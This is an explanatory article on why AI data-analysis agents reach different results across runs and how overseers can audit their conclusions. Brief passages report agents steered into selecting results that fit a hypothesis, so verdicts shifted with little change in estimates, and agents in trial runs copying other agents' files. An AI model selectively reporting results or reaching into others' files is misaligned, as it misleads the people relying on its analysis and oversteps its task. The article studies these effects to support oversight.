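# Run-to-run variability of agent-written analysis code and how to audit its conclusions

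## What it means for an agent's analysis to differ between runs

An AI agent for data analysis is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output, and continues until it reports an answer. It usually writes the code from scratch for each question, so two runs on the same question and data can follow different procedures and sometimes reach different conclusions. Auditing a conclusion means finding out how much of it comes from the data and how much from the choices the agent happened to make in that run.

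In an invented example, a public agency wants to know whether the share of complaints it resolves within thirty days changed between 2024 and 2025. It gives an agent a random sample of 4,000 complaint records from each year. In the 2024 sample, every record has a closing date, and the agency resolved 960 complaints on time, or 24%. In the 2025 sample, it resolved 860 on time and 2,340 late, and the other 800 records have no closing date. A blank may mean that the complaint is still open, or that a clerk closed it without filling in the field.

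In one run, the agent drops the blank records, divides 860 by 3,200, and reports that the rate rose to 26.9%. In another run, with the same prompt and files, it counts every blank as a complaint not resolved on time, divides 860 by 4,000, and reports that the rate fell to 21.5%. Neither program has a bug. Within the sample, the rate rose if the agency resolved more than 100 of the 800 blank complaints on time and fell if it resolved fewer, but the files don't show how many of them it resolved on time.

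Real datasets have gaps of this kind. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tried to reproduce a published study of immigration and public support for social policy. One income variable in the 1996 survey coded "no answer" as 999,996, and neither the article nor its supplement explained how the original researchers had handled it. The agents had to guess at this and three other undocumented choices. Their guesses differed between runs, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 per outcome. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) reports the same problem in government appointment records from New Brunswick, where 1.5% of records lacked an organisation's name and scripts differed on whether to keep them. Unlike the complaints example,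 neither study isolates a pair of runs that reached opposite conclusions only because they handled missing records differently, since other choices varied at the same time.

### Between the question and the answer

The agent starts by reading the files, their column names, and any documentation. It then decides what to measure and which records to include, writes a program to do the analysis, and executes it. If the program fails or the output looks odd, the agent revises the code and executes it again. Finally, it interprets the numbers and writes a conclusion.

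In the main experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, each run covered all of this with no human intervention and no memory of earlier runs. The agents could install software and search the web. They wrote a research design, then the code, then a conclusion on whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policy. Runs rarely produced only one estimate. Claude Code averaged 53 per run and Codex 18, so the conclusion was a summary of many results.

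Analyses have the most room to differ early in this process. Cui and Alexander split their task into five steps: combine twelve yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same post, total the appointments by organisation and year, fit a regression line, and draw a chart. The models' output matched a human analyst's least often at the identification and totalling steps, and more often at the regression. Identifying a reappointment means deciding which of several matching records came first, and programs that sort the records or break ties differently will pick different ones. Even if the programs then run the regression correctly, they may be using different rows. The models wrote either one script for the whole task or a separate script for each step, and could not revise a script after it had run. Agents do more than this, and Cui and Alexander acknowledge that an agent able to inspect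 and correct its work might behave differently.

### The terms an auditor needs

An analysis's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the agency, a usable estimand would be the share of all complaints filed in 2025 that it resolved within thirty days, minus the same share for 2024. "Whether the rate changed" is too vague to be an estimand. Both runs in the example could have been estimating that difference in shares, with different assumptions about the blanks.

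Different runs often measure different things. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that worked independently on the same New York Stock Exchange trading data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the average price of a traded share rose. The results differ because the agents defined "volume" differently, and more careful statistics would not resolve that.

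A *fork* is a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. Choosing between dollars and shares is a fork, and so is deciding how to treat blanks. Some forks look like computational details. In the same trading data, some agents judged market efficiency by autocorrelation, the degree to which one price movement predicts the next. The median estimated trend was −0.6% or +1.6% a year, depending on whether agents kept the sign of that number or took its absolute value. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) lists more ordinary forks, such as how many background variables to adjust for, which regression method to use, and whether to pool the years.

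A *specification* is a complete set of choices, with one option chosen at each fork. An analysis with ten independent forks of two options each has 1,024 specifications, and an agent usually reports a handful of them in a run.

The remaining terms concern chance. The agency examined a sample, and another random sample of 4,000 would have given a slightly different rate. The *standard error* is the typical size of that wobble. For the run that dropped the blanks, the estimated change is +2.9 percentage points, and the usual formula for a difference between two shares gives

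√(0.24 × 0.76 / 4,000 + 0.269 × 0.731 / 3,200) ≈ 0.010,

or about one percentage point.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from +0.8 to +4.9 points. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, provided the assumptions behind them hold. The *p-value*, here about 0.005, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. It does not mean there is a 99.5% chance that the rate rose. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which for a simple comparison like this amounts to a 95% interval that excludes zero.

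The run that counted the blanks as failures has an estimate of −2.5 points, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.7 and a p-value of about 0.008. Both runs' estimates are statistically significant, but they have opposite signs and their intervals do not overlap. This can happen because each interval accounts for sampling variation and takes the treatment of the blanks as given. Researchers call the uncertainty that comes from analysts' differing choices *nonstandard error*, and no single run's standard error includes it.

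### Four things that can differ

When somebody complains that an agent "gave a different answer", the difference may be in the text of the code, the specification that the code implements, the number it returned, or the *verdict*, meaning the conclusion in words that the agent drew from the number.

| What differs | How it could look in the complaints case |
|---|---|
| Text of the code | One program deletes the blank rows and then averages; another calls an averaging function that skips blanks |
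| Specification | One program drops the blanks; another counts them as not resolved on time |
| Number | A change of +2.9 points against −2.5 |
| Verdict | From the same +2.9 points, "the rate improved" against "no change large enough to matter" |

The two programs in the table's top row share hardly a line of code, but both return 26.9%, so the difference between them is harmless. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) formalise this idea for software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. Let π be a function that takes a result and keeps only the properties that matter to whoever uses it next. Two results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). For a coding agent, π might keep the tested behaviour and the security findings and discard the wording of the code. An auditor of a data analysis can use the same definition, but has to decide in advance what π keeps. A difference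 in the second decimal place matters to someone who will put the number into a budget, but not to someone who will act only on the direction of a change.

Runs that agree on one of these things can still differ on the others. Different specifications can produce the same number. For example, a run that fills each blank with the average of the known 2025 records also gets 26.9%. Sharing a specification doesn't guarantee the same number either. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Codex the original study's model specification but withheld its code, two of five runs reproduced at least 95.8% of the published figures and others reproduced almost none. They think it plausible that some runs recovered the original software's estimation routine and rounding, while others wrote an internally consistent Python version whose results differed slightly from the original. Yet agents given that information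 matched the published study on the sign and statistical significance of each result more than 91% of the time, so most of the numerical differences would not have changed a reader's conclusion.

Two runs can also reach different verdicts from the same estimate if they use different rules to interpret it. Suppose both estimate a change of +2.9 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. One run may declare an improvement because the interval excludes zero, while another may not because it requires a rise of at least five points. Stating a *decision rule* before the results are seen removes that freedom, but many runs don't state one.

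Alizadeh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an agent's conclusion can change when its estimates barely do. Under a neutral prompt, 2 of 20 Claude Code runs concluded that the immigration hypothesis had support. Under a prompt that told the agent to select the results closest to the hypothesis, 18 of 20 did. The average share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Codex's conclusions changed much less, with the number of runs finding support rising from 3 to 5. Because the prompts differed, this is not run-to-run variation, but it shows that comparing only coefficients can miss a near-total change in what the agent concludes. Human analysts show a milder mismatch between results and conclusions. In the earlier study that supplied the task, 73 research teams analysed the same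 data, and the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Disciplines define "reproducible", "robust" and "replicable" in conflicting ways, so an audit needs fixed meanings. An analysis is *reproducible* if the same data and the same code give the same result. Cui and Alexander quote a slightly wider definition from the US National Academies, "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". The definition based on code is more useful here because an agent can follow the same method in new code. A conclusion is *robust* if it survives other defensible analyses of the same data, and *replicable* if it holds up in new data.

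Running an agent's analysis again can mean two things. *Re-execution* means running the saved code from an earlier run, with no model involved. A *fresh run* is an independent attempt in which the agent writes its code from scratch. Re-execution tests reproducibility. The script that dropped the blanks should return 26.9% every time it runs, but a hundred identical results would not show whether dropping the blanks was sensible.

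Fresh runs can help test whether a conclusion is robust, because each may make different analytical choices, but the test is imperfect. A fresh run may disagree with the original only because it contains a mistake, in which case the disagreement is not evidence against the original. Agreement can also mislead, because a model may tend to make the same choice in every run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, every agent built on Anthropic's Opus model measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of those built on its Sonnet model used autocorrelation. Someone who repeated the analysis only with Opus would have seen every run use variance ratios and might have concluded that no other measure was reasonable.

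Neither operation tests replicability, which requires another sample. Another sample would not resolve the agency's problem either. If a new batch of 2025 records had the same proportion of blanks, each program's answer would probably replicate, even though the two answers are opposite.

### Why this matters to an overseer

A manager, reviewer or regulator who relies on an agent's conclusion usually sees one report from one run. That report doesn't show what other runs would have concluded, and reading it closely may not reveal this. In the experiments of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Independent AI reviewers still passed 86% of the reports on method, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Using personas is a harder test than repeating one neutral prompt, but reviewers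 would face the same difficulty with either, because most reports looked competent when read alone.

Agents are also taking over more of the analysis people rely on, including inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's finance, engineering and research teams use an in-house data agent to answer questions about the company's data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Most of that is presumably software rather than data analysis, but the same page describes an April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. When an agent's findings inform how a laboratory supervises its next model, it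 matters whether a second run would have produced the same findings.

An audit of such a conclusion has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How far do agents' answers differ when the data and the question stay the same?
2. Why does one prompt lead to different code at all?
3. Does the saved code return the reported result when somebody executes it again?
4. How widely do fresh runs spread around that result?
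5. Which choices produce the disagreement, including any that the agent made in the code and left out of its written report?
6. Are any of those choices errors, and how strong does the evidence have to be for the decision at hand?
7. Did anyone, the agent included, select the result or steer the analysis towards it?
8. Which parts of the procedure should the overseer fix before the next use?
9. What can the overseer still conclude if the answers go on disagreeing?

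## How much answers differ on the same data and question

The difference between two runs depends mostly on how much the agent has to decide for itself. In a March 2026 experiment, 150 agents estimated trends in the same market data. For one trend, the middle half of the estimates fell within half a percentage point of each other. For another, the agents split into two groups whose estimates were almost eleven points apart.

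The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the estimates, which is the difference between the largest and smallest estimates left after dropping the top and bottom quarters. A single run with a bug that returns an absurd number hardly affects it, so it describes typical disagreement well. However, a group of runs can have a small interquartile range and still include a few wildly wrong answers.

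### A routine task with detailed instructions

Cui and Alexander gave the models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to prepare New Brunswick records of 3,718 appointments to 43 organisations between 2013 and 2024, then fit a line relating an organisation's reappointment rate in a given year to the number of appointments it made. The main estimate was the slope of that line.

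The experiment, published in February 2026, used six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. It tested each model with two prompt styles (one script or five) and four settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. Ten attempts at each combination gave 480 in total. GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature, so all 80 of its attempts used that setting.

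The five-script attempts tended to fail more often because an error in one script stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 finished all its single-script attempts but none of its five-script ones, which all failed at the second step because of a file path problem. An overseer would notice these failures because they produce no answer.

The finished attempts are harder to judge because almost all of them produced files with the right columns and plausible values. Their numbers often differed, even between attempts with the same model, prompt and temperature. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably remove the differences.

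Many of the differences came from how scripts handled the tied records and missing organisation names described earlier. Some scripts also left out a yearly file or read the years differently. When a model's reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower.

Choices like these have only a few options each, which would explain why the slopes gathered in clusters. The slopes varied in sign as well as size, but most attempts found no significant relationship. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if its *t-statistic*, the estimate divided by its standard error, is beyond about 2 in either direction. Most attempts had a t-statistic near zero, and only a few of the single-script attempts and none of the five-script ones went beyond 2. Repeating the analysis would therefore usually have given the same answer about whether there was a significant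 relationship, but a forecast based on the slope would have depended on the run.

The agreement on "no" is probably due partly to the data. A slope near zero with a large standard error can change a lot without becoming significant. The same differences in data preparation could easily have changed the answer for a relationship closer to the significance threshold.

Cui and Alexander's models could not inspect and fix their output, but agents that can do so also vary from run to run. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested two agents on reusing published neuroscience datasets and graded each part of the work against a reference. Grades changed between runs for more than 20% of the subtasks, and about 5% went from a match to an incorrect answer. A few tasks were hard for the agents every time, but most errors appeared in only some runs.

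### Open questions about market data

The 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* had more freedom. All were Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. They analyzed about 7 billion rows of data, covering every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent had to determine whether six named properties of the market had changed. For each property, it had to choose a measure, estimate the average change per year, and report a standard error.

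Each agent worked in a sealed container. In trial runs without one, agents found and copied other agents' files, which would have made them look more consistent than they were. The results below come from the first stage of the experiment, before any agent saw a review or another agent's report.

The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer, and the realized spread is roughly what a dealer keeps of that gap after the price has moved. Price impact is how far a trade moves the price. A market is called efficient here if its past price movements do not help predict the next one.

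| Property | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range (points) | Choice that explains most of the variation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Volatility | +3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread | +4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
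| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

The interquartile range of 10.7 points in the volume row is the distance between the agents that counted dollars (+6.1%) and those that counted shares (−4.6%). Within each group, the range was at most 0.25 points. The median of +5.84% falls among the dollar estimates because only 60 of the 150 agents counted shares. If another 16 had done so, the median would have been negative.

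All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so an overseer who checked only one run's p-value would have found a firm result, whichever group the run belonged to.

The experiment also compared the spread of the agents' estimates with the standard errors that the agents reported. Across the six properties, the interquartile range of the estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the median agent's standard error, and for four properties it was more than three times that error. Running one fixed analysis on many fresh samples of trading would give an interquartile range of about 1.35 standard errors if the estimates were normally distributed. So for those four properties, the agents' choices spread the estimates more than twice as widely as sampling error would have.

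Efficiency, price impact and volume were among the four, and each can be measured in several ways. Agreeing on what to measure helps, but estimates can still vary widely. The agents all worked from a single concept of the realized spread, yet their estimates had an interquartile range of more than five points. The way they weighted trades explained only 14% of the variation, so the rest must have come from other choices, combinations of choices, or mistakes.

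### Many estimates and one verdict

In the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to produce estimates and end each run with one of three conclusions: support, lack of support, or not testable. In the default version, published in June 2026, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex used GPT-5.5, with 20 runs each. The agents had to cover six policy areas, from pensions to housing, but they could choose the countries, the survey years, the measures of immigration and the statistical model.

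The number of estimates per run ranged from 14 to 107 for Claude Code (1,058 in total) and from 2 to 58 for Codex (359 in total). Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. Claude Code's main analysis put the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving into the same regression, and Codex's tested them separately.

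On average, 77% of the estimates in a Claude Code run had a 95% confidence interval that included zero, about 19% were significantly negative (as the hypothesis predicts), and 4% were significantly positive. For Codex, the figures were 61%, 23% and 16%.

Most runs drew the same conclusion from this mixture, and only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs found support. Two Claude Code runs picked at random would therefore reach different verdicts 19% of the time, and two Codex runs 27% of the time. These rates are close to those in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), where two runs on the same simulated data disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

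Twenty runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. With two supportive runs in 20, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and with three, from 3% to 38%. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude Code or Codex is more consistent.

The prompt may also have encouraged agreement by telling both agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, and that this counted provisionally as evidence against the hypothesis. This gave an agent with mixed estimates an obvious default conclusion. Without this information, the verdicts might have been more evenly divided, though the experiment did not test this.

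### How far human analysts differ

Human researchers disagree in much the same way. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether players with dark skin were more likely to get a red card. The teams reported odds ratios, here the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin, so 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

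The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of background variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their findings, and nor did other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work. The spread is therefore hard to attribute to a few weak teams.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) later gave the football question to AI agents and scored how firmly each analysis answered yes, on a scale up to 100. 86% of the agents' analyses scored above 50, compared with 76% of the original human ones. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes around 70 and a weak no around 40. An overseer who saw only two or three runs from the same cluster would have had little sign that the other existed.

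The immigration task comes from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 161 human researchers in 73 teams. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and their recorded method choices explained very little of the variation. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how much method choices explained for the agents. In Codex's runs, 15 influential choices explained 22% of the variation among the estimates within a run, compared with 2% within a human team and about 1% in Claude Code's runs. Codex's disagreements may therefore be easier to trace to method choices than the human ones, but Claude Code's apparently are not.

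The agents and the human teams reached similar verdicts. Eight of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, so two teams picked at random would reach different verdicts about 20% of the time.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that Breznau and colleagues had tested several hypotheses at once. The teams could choose between two measures of immigration, or four counting alternative sources, and the study covered six areas of policy, which makes at least twelve versions of the question before anyone chooses a statistical model. If immigration reduced support for housing policy but left support for pensions unchanged, two teams could each report one of these results without contradicting each other. The objection applies equally to the agents, who worked with the same six areas and similar measures, and to the choice between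 dollars and shares in the market data. Some of the disagreement counted in these experiments therefore comes from teams and agents answering different questions.

A later project, led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, gave its analysts a narrower target. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, producing 504 reanalyses in total.

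Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result in *Cohen's d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.2. Agreement on the conclusion was much higher. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

Even with a specific claim to check, about a quarter of competent reanalyses did not confirm it, though few contradicted it outright. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release about the project, adds that observational studies proved less robust than experimental ones. An experimenter settles many questions in advance by deciding who receives which treatment and what to record, while an analyst working with observational data has to settle more of them afterwards.

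### Agents and humans on one task in finance

These experiments used different data, so they don't show whether agents disagree more or less than people do. A direct comparison requires giving both groups the same task, and finance has an unusually large one. In the 2024 study that introduced the term "nonstandard error", Albert Menkveld and colleagues asked 164 research teams to test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. The variation between teams was about as large as the standard errors the teams reported.

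Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, repeated that experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They used the model's 11 December 2025 version for all 158 runs. The agent received the same instructions as the human teams. Because the data were confidential, it worked from a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own machines. If the code failed or left results missing, the agent revised it.

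The table gives the estimated yearly change in each property, in per cent. "Client" trades are those that brokers make on behalf of customers.

| Property | Median, GPT-5.2 | Median, human teams | Interquartile range, GPT-5.2 | Interquartile range, human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of client trades made by market order | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
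| Efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realized spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent's estimates were generally less dispersed than the human teams'. The agent's interquartile range was narrower on three of the six properties, tied on one and wider on two. The conclusion is better supported toward the extremes, since the range containing the middle 80% of estimates was narrower for the agent on five of the six. For clients' trading revenue, that range was 11.5 points for the agent and 248.5 for the human teams.

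The exception is the share of client trades made by market order, an order to trade at once at the best available price. This should be one of the easiest questions, because the dataset flags both client trades and market orders. The agent's median was close to the human median, but a tenth of its runs gave growth of 120% a year or more, and one gave 981%.

Huang and colleagues separated the choice of method from its execution by matching each run to the nearest path through a fixed list of options and using that path's estimate. With these estimates, the agent's interquartile range for market orders was zero. The huge numbers evidently came from something not on the list, which could have been a coding error or an unusual way of converting a trend into a percentage.

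The same matching revealed a difference in the typical answer. For efficiency, the agent's median became +3.5% a year and the human teams' became −4.8%, mainly because they estimated trends differently. All 158 agent runs fitted a straight line through the yearly, monthly or daily values. Only 36% of the human teams fitted a line, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next.

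The human answers are not necessarily better than the agent's. Huang and colleagues point out that averaging daily relative changes and compounding them over a year biases the estimate downwards, and they count the agent's avoiding this method as an improvement. They call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", without taking a position on which side is right. They also found that the eight human teams with the best credentials, reproducible code and high peer ratings had medians very close to those of the whole human group, so weak teams are unlikely to explain the gap between human and agent results.

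The agent also did less to clean the data than the human teams did. Of the teams, 34% removed or capped extreme values when measuring efficiency, and 24% dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day. None of the agent's runs did either. This may be due more to the set-up than to GPT-5.2, because an analyst who has never seen the data has little reason to suspect outliers. An agent that could plot the values might have behaved differently.

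Other comparisons are more mixed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the spread in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* as comparable to that in human studies. In the immigration experiment, the distribution of both agents' estimates was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human teams for jobs, unemployment and income differences. Claude Code's estimates varied less than the human teams' on housing and health. The evidence supports the claim that agents produce fewer extreme answers than human teams on most questions, but not that they agree more in general.

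### Spread within one model and between models

Runs can disagree because one model varies from run to run, because different models tend to analyze data differently, or both. If an overseer has only one agent, repeating its analysis can reveal only the first kind of variation.

Runs of a single model can use different measures. In the finance experiment, 71% of GPT-5.2's runs measured efficiency with variance ratios and 29% with autocorrelation. The runs split 51% to 49% on whether to measure volume in euros or in contracts.

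For other choices, all or nearly all of one model's agents can pick the same option, while another model's agents pick the opposite one just as consistently. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had opposite preferences about efficiency, as described earlier, and also differed on whether to take logarithms. For three of the six market properties, 64% to 88% of the Opus agents took logarithms, compared with 4% to 31% of the Sonnet agents. The distributions of the two models' estimates differed significantly for all six properties. *When AI Analysts Disagree* attributes much of the total spread to such differences between the models.

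The experiment then repeated its first stage with 36 Codex agents from another company, half running GPT-5.2-Codex and half GPT-5.3-Codex, and 35 finished. Where the question was clear, the two companies' agents had almost the same median estimates. For the quoted spread, both medians were −6.2% a year, and for volatility they were +2.9% for Codex and +3.1% for Claude.

When measuring volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares. Their estimates had an interquartile range of 1.7 points, against 10.7 for the Claude agents. The one Codex agent that counted dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude figure of 6.1%, so the difference between the two companies' agents came almost entirely from what they chose to count. A test of Codex alone would have missed most of the ambiguity in the word "volume".

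In the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues scored each pair of regressions by dividing the number of methodological choices they shared by the number that either used, so a score of 1 means identical choices. The median was 0.70 for two Codex regressions, about 0.45 for two Claude Code regressions, and 0.55 for one of each. Two Claude Code regressions were typically less alike than one from Claude Code and one from Codex. Some pairs come from the same run, where an agent varies its method on purpose to test its result, so the scores overstate how much separate runs differ. They still suggest that Opus 4.7 alone produces a wide range of methods.

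A reasonable method can be missing from every run, even when an overseer adds more runs or models. All 150 Claude agents estimated their market trends by fitting a line, and so did all 158 runs of GPT-5.2 on the European data. Huang and colleagues found that three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, made similar choices. Yet the human teams most often averaged relative changes. *When AI Analysts Disagree* suggests that the wording of its instructions may have favoured fitting a line. Wording can't be the whole explanation in the European experiment, because the human teams had read the same instructions.

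Newer models have since replaced all of these. The later stages of *When AI Analysts Disagree* used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. The exact percentages probably won't hold for newer models, so an overseer would have to measure the spread again for the model in use.

### Which questions give a small spread

Agents agree most closely when the data already contain the quantity in question and there is one usual way to calculate it, as with the quoted spread and clients' share of volume. Their answers differ more when the question uses a word with several accepted measures, such as "efficiency" or "volume", or when it doesn't specify the population, the period or the outcome, as in the immigration task.

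Choices that differ between runs do not always change the answer much, though. GPT-5.2's runs split evenly between measuring volume in euros and in contracts, but their estimates of clients' share of volume had an interquartile range of only 0.1 points. A share divides one volume by another, so the price largely cancels out. It does not cancel out in the growth of total volume, where the similar choice between dollars and shares changed the sign of the estimate. An overseer who finds that runs made different choices still has to check how much each choice changes the answer.

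Whether runs agree on the direction of an effect also depends on its size. The median trend in the efficiency of the US market was −0.06% a year, with an interquartile range of 2.43 points, so roughly half the agents found a rise and half a fall. The quoted spread was falling by 6.2% a year, with an interquartile range of 0.43 points, so few agents probably found a rise. When an effect is close to zero, its direction is unreliable, but runs can still agree that it is not significant, as most did in New Brunswick.

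The complaints example from the start looks easy by comparison, because it asks for a share with an ordinary definition and most of the records have the dates needed to calculate it. But a fifth of the 2025 records have no closing date, so the agency's rate for that year could be anything from 21.5%, if it resolved none of those complaints on time, to 41.5%, if it resolved them all on time. If only 1.5% of the records had lacked a closing date, the proportion that lacked an organisation's name in New Brunswick, the way an analysis handled them could have changed the rate by at most 1.5 points.

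## Why the same prompt gives different code, and what coding benchmarks show

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one. The model then calculates new probabilities from all the text so far, including that token. Two runs with the same prompt start from the same probabilities, but the software can pick different tokens at any step, which changes the probabilities for the rest of the program.

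In the complaints example, suppose the agent is about to handle the blank closing dates, and its next token will be either "drop", which begins a command that deletes the records with blank dates, or "fill", which begins one that marks them as late. That token determines whether the agent reports a rise or a fall. If "drop" has a probability of 60% and "fill" has 40%, about six runs in ten will delete the records.

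The temperature setting changes these odds. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds at 60 to 40, 0.5 makes them 69 to 31, and 0.2 makes them 88 to 12. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run drops the blanks.

An agent also reads the output of the commands it writes, so a different token can change the information it has later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens. The task was to add a feature to Django, a Python web framework. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory.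 The first run later inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second studied the surrounding code more carefully, found the right place and passed the tests.

Most pairs of runs separate even sooner. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. An early difference is often harmless, because two runs can word their reasoning differently and still write equivalent code. But the runs then make nearly all their choices based on different text.

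### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, an earlier study of ChatGPT by Shuyin Ouyang and colleagues, published in 2025, found that repeated requests for code gave different implementations even when the software always took the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1 after the first addition, but gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports getting 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. A language model calculates its probabilities using a huge number of such sums.

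Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same answer every time. The company argues against a common explanation for the changing order when a model generates text, which is that the processor does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

The *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes between runs. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone on the server, it is faster to split the sum between two parts of the processor, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). When there are enough requests to keep the whole processor busy, each part handles complete requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits. Users can't control how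 busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

These differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but this can happen many times in a long text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

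Once one token differs, the rest of the answer usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared 350 answers generated one at a time with answers to the same requests generated on a shared server. In most cases, the two versions matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched immediately after it. In a data analysis, near-ties between tokens seem likely where there are two defensible options, although none of these experiments tested that.

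Changes to the model or to tool outputs can also cause variation, independently of rounding. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the same prompt may go to a different model a month later. Using a dated version, as Huang and colleagues did in their finance experiment, reduces that risk. Tool outputs may change because a web search returns new pages, an installer fetches a newer version of a statistics package, or a slow command times out. Bjarnason and colleagues list tools and timing as possible sources of variation but do not measure how much each contributes.

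### Making a model's output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposes adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which it calls *batch invariance*. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the model runs more slowly. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

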